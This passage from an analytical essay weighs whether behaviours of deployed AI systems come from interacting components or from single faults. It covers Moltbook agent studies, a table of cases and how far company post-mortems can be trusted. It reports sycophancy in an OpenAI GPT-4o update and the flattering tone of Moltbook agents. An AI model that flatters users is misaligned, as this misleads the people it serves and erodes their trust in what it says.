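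In Li's data, the distinctive features of a thread's first post faded quickly in the replies, with a half-life of 0.58 replies for human-started threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones. In the terms used for the companion's feedback loop, these are gains of about 0.30 and 0.38 per reply, far below the value of 1 at which a theme would begin to reinforce itself. Nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, so few threads had much chance to develop anyway.

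Other studies found patterns that are harder to attribute to prompting. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from their stated personalities. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. This influence of one agent's text on another's is plausibly an interaction between agents. The effect of upvotes is less certain, because an owner who sees a popular post may tell the agent to write more like it.

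*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the agents formed a connected network with short paths between members, as in human social networks, but rarely had sustained exchanges. It leaves open whether this is a thin imitation of social life or a different kind of agent behaviour.

*Form Without Function* (2026) comes closest to tracing behaviour to particular components, by comparing what agents did before and after the site's instructions changed. The volume of posts and comments, the amount of spam and the rate of upvotes all shifted. Hard limits worked overnight, while gentle advice had little effect. The agents' similar identities, flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, so the study attributes these to the language models. The inference is sensible, but it relies on a comparison over time on a site where much else was changing.

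Experimenters can avoid that problem by running their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) placed agents on Moltbook and varied their personality, model and operating rules. One set of rules gives an agent full autonomy to post and leaves its memory on, while another forbids it to keep any memory. Varying the rules deliberately is an improvement, but if two sets differ in both autonomy and memory, comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

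### The cases on the same axes

The table uses the four axes from the discussion of definitions and adds a column for what the published evidence supports. "Foreseen" means foreseen at the time of release.

| Case | Foreseen | Explained | Describable in component terms | Wanted | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routers in step | No | Yes | No | No | Interaction between copies of one component |
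| Route flap damping | No | Yes | Yes | No | Interaction between two features |
| Ethernet capture | No | Yes | No | No | Interaction between copies of one component |
| Autonet's endless broadcast | No | Yes | Arguable | No | Interaction between a loose cable and a forwarding rule |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | As a risk | Partly | Arguable | No, though test users liked it | Interaction plausible, not established |
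| Claude: wrong servers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Single fault, which an interaction spread |
| Claude: stray characters | No | Yes | Yes | No | Single fault |
| Claude: missing tokens | No | Yes | Yes | No | Single fault, which a workaround had hidden |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | By Anthropic at first, not by many users | Neither |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | No | Single fault, which a display change partly hid |
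| Claude Code: word limits | No | Partly | Yes | No | Harm from one line; interaction not established |
| Moltbook's religion and manifestos | Unclear | Partly | Arguable | Depends on the owner | Neither; signs of human prompting in most cases |

The three cases from Mogul's catalogue are the clearest interactions, partly because researchers have had decades to study them and can reproduce them in a laboratory. The Moltbook row covers only the posts that made the site famous. The spread of hostility within threads would need its own row, with "interaction between agents" as the most likely entry.

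### How far to trust a published cause

Removing a change and seeing the fault disappear does not prove how the change caused it. OpenAI withdrew a whole bundle of changes, so the rollback alone could not show which one was responsible. Anthropic rolled back its token-selection code on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, but it had failed to reproduce the compiler bug on that model, so an improvement there would not have confirmed the diagnosis. A program that triggers the fault on demand is much better evidence. Restoring the suspected change on a test system to see whether the fault returns would also help.

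Causes found afterwards are easy to overrate. A large company makes many changes in any week, and one that coincides with complaints will look suspicious even if it is harmless. OpenAI has not published how often its expert testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is unclear how much weight the company should have given their unease, even though it now seems like a warning to heed. Investigations also change direction. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows that the company added another affected model, Opus 3, on the same day it announced that it had identified the causes.

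Companies also decide how much to disclose. In a blog note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second still omits the weights for the reward signals and any measurements of sycophancy before and after each change. Anthropic's accounts contain more figures, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests behind them or check the company's assurance that it never lowers quality on purpose. The detail about the bugs does make that assurance easier to believe.

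The selection of cases is probably the biggest problem. Complicated faults are likely to be missing here, as they are from the fault surveys, and a case appears only if the company is willing to publish it. A company that cannot explain a problem has much less to write about. That alone may be why single faults outnumber interactions among the table's cases from Anthropic's products.
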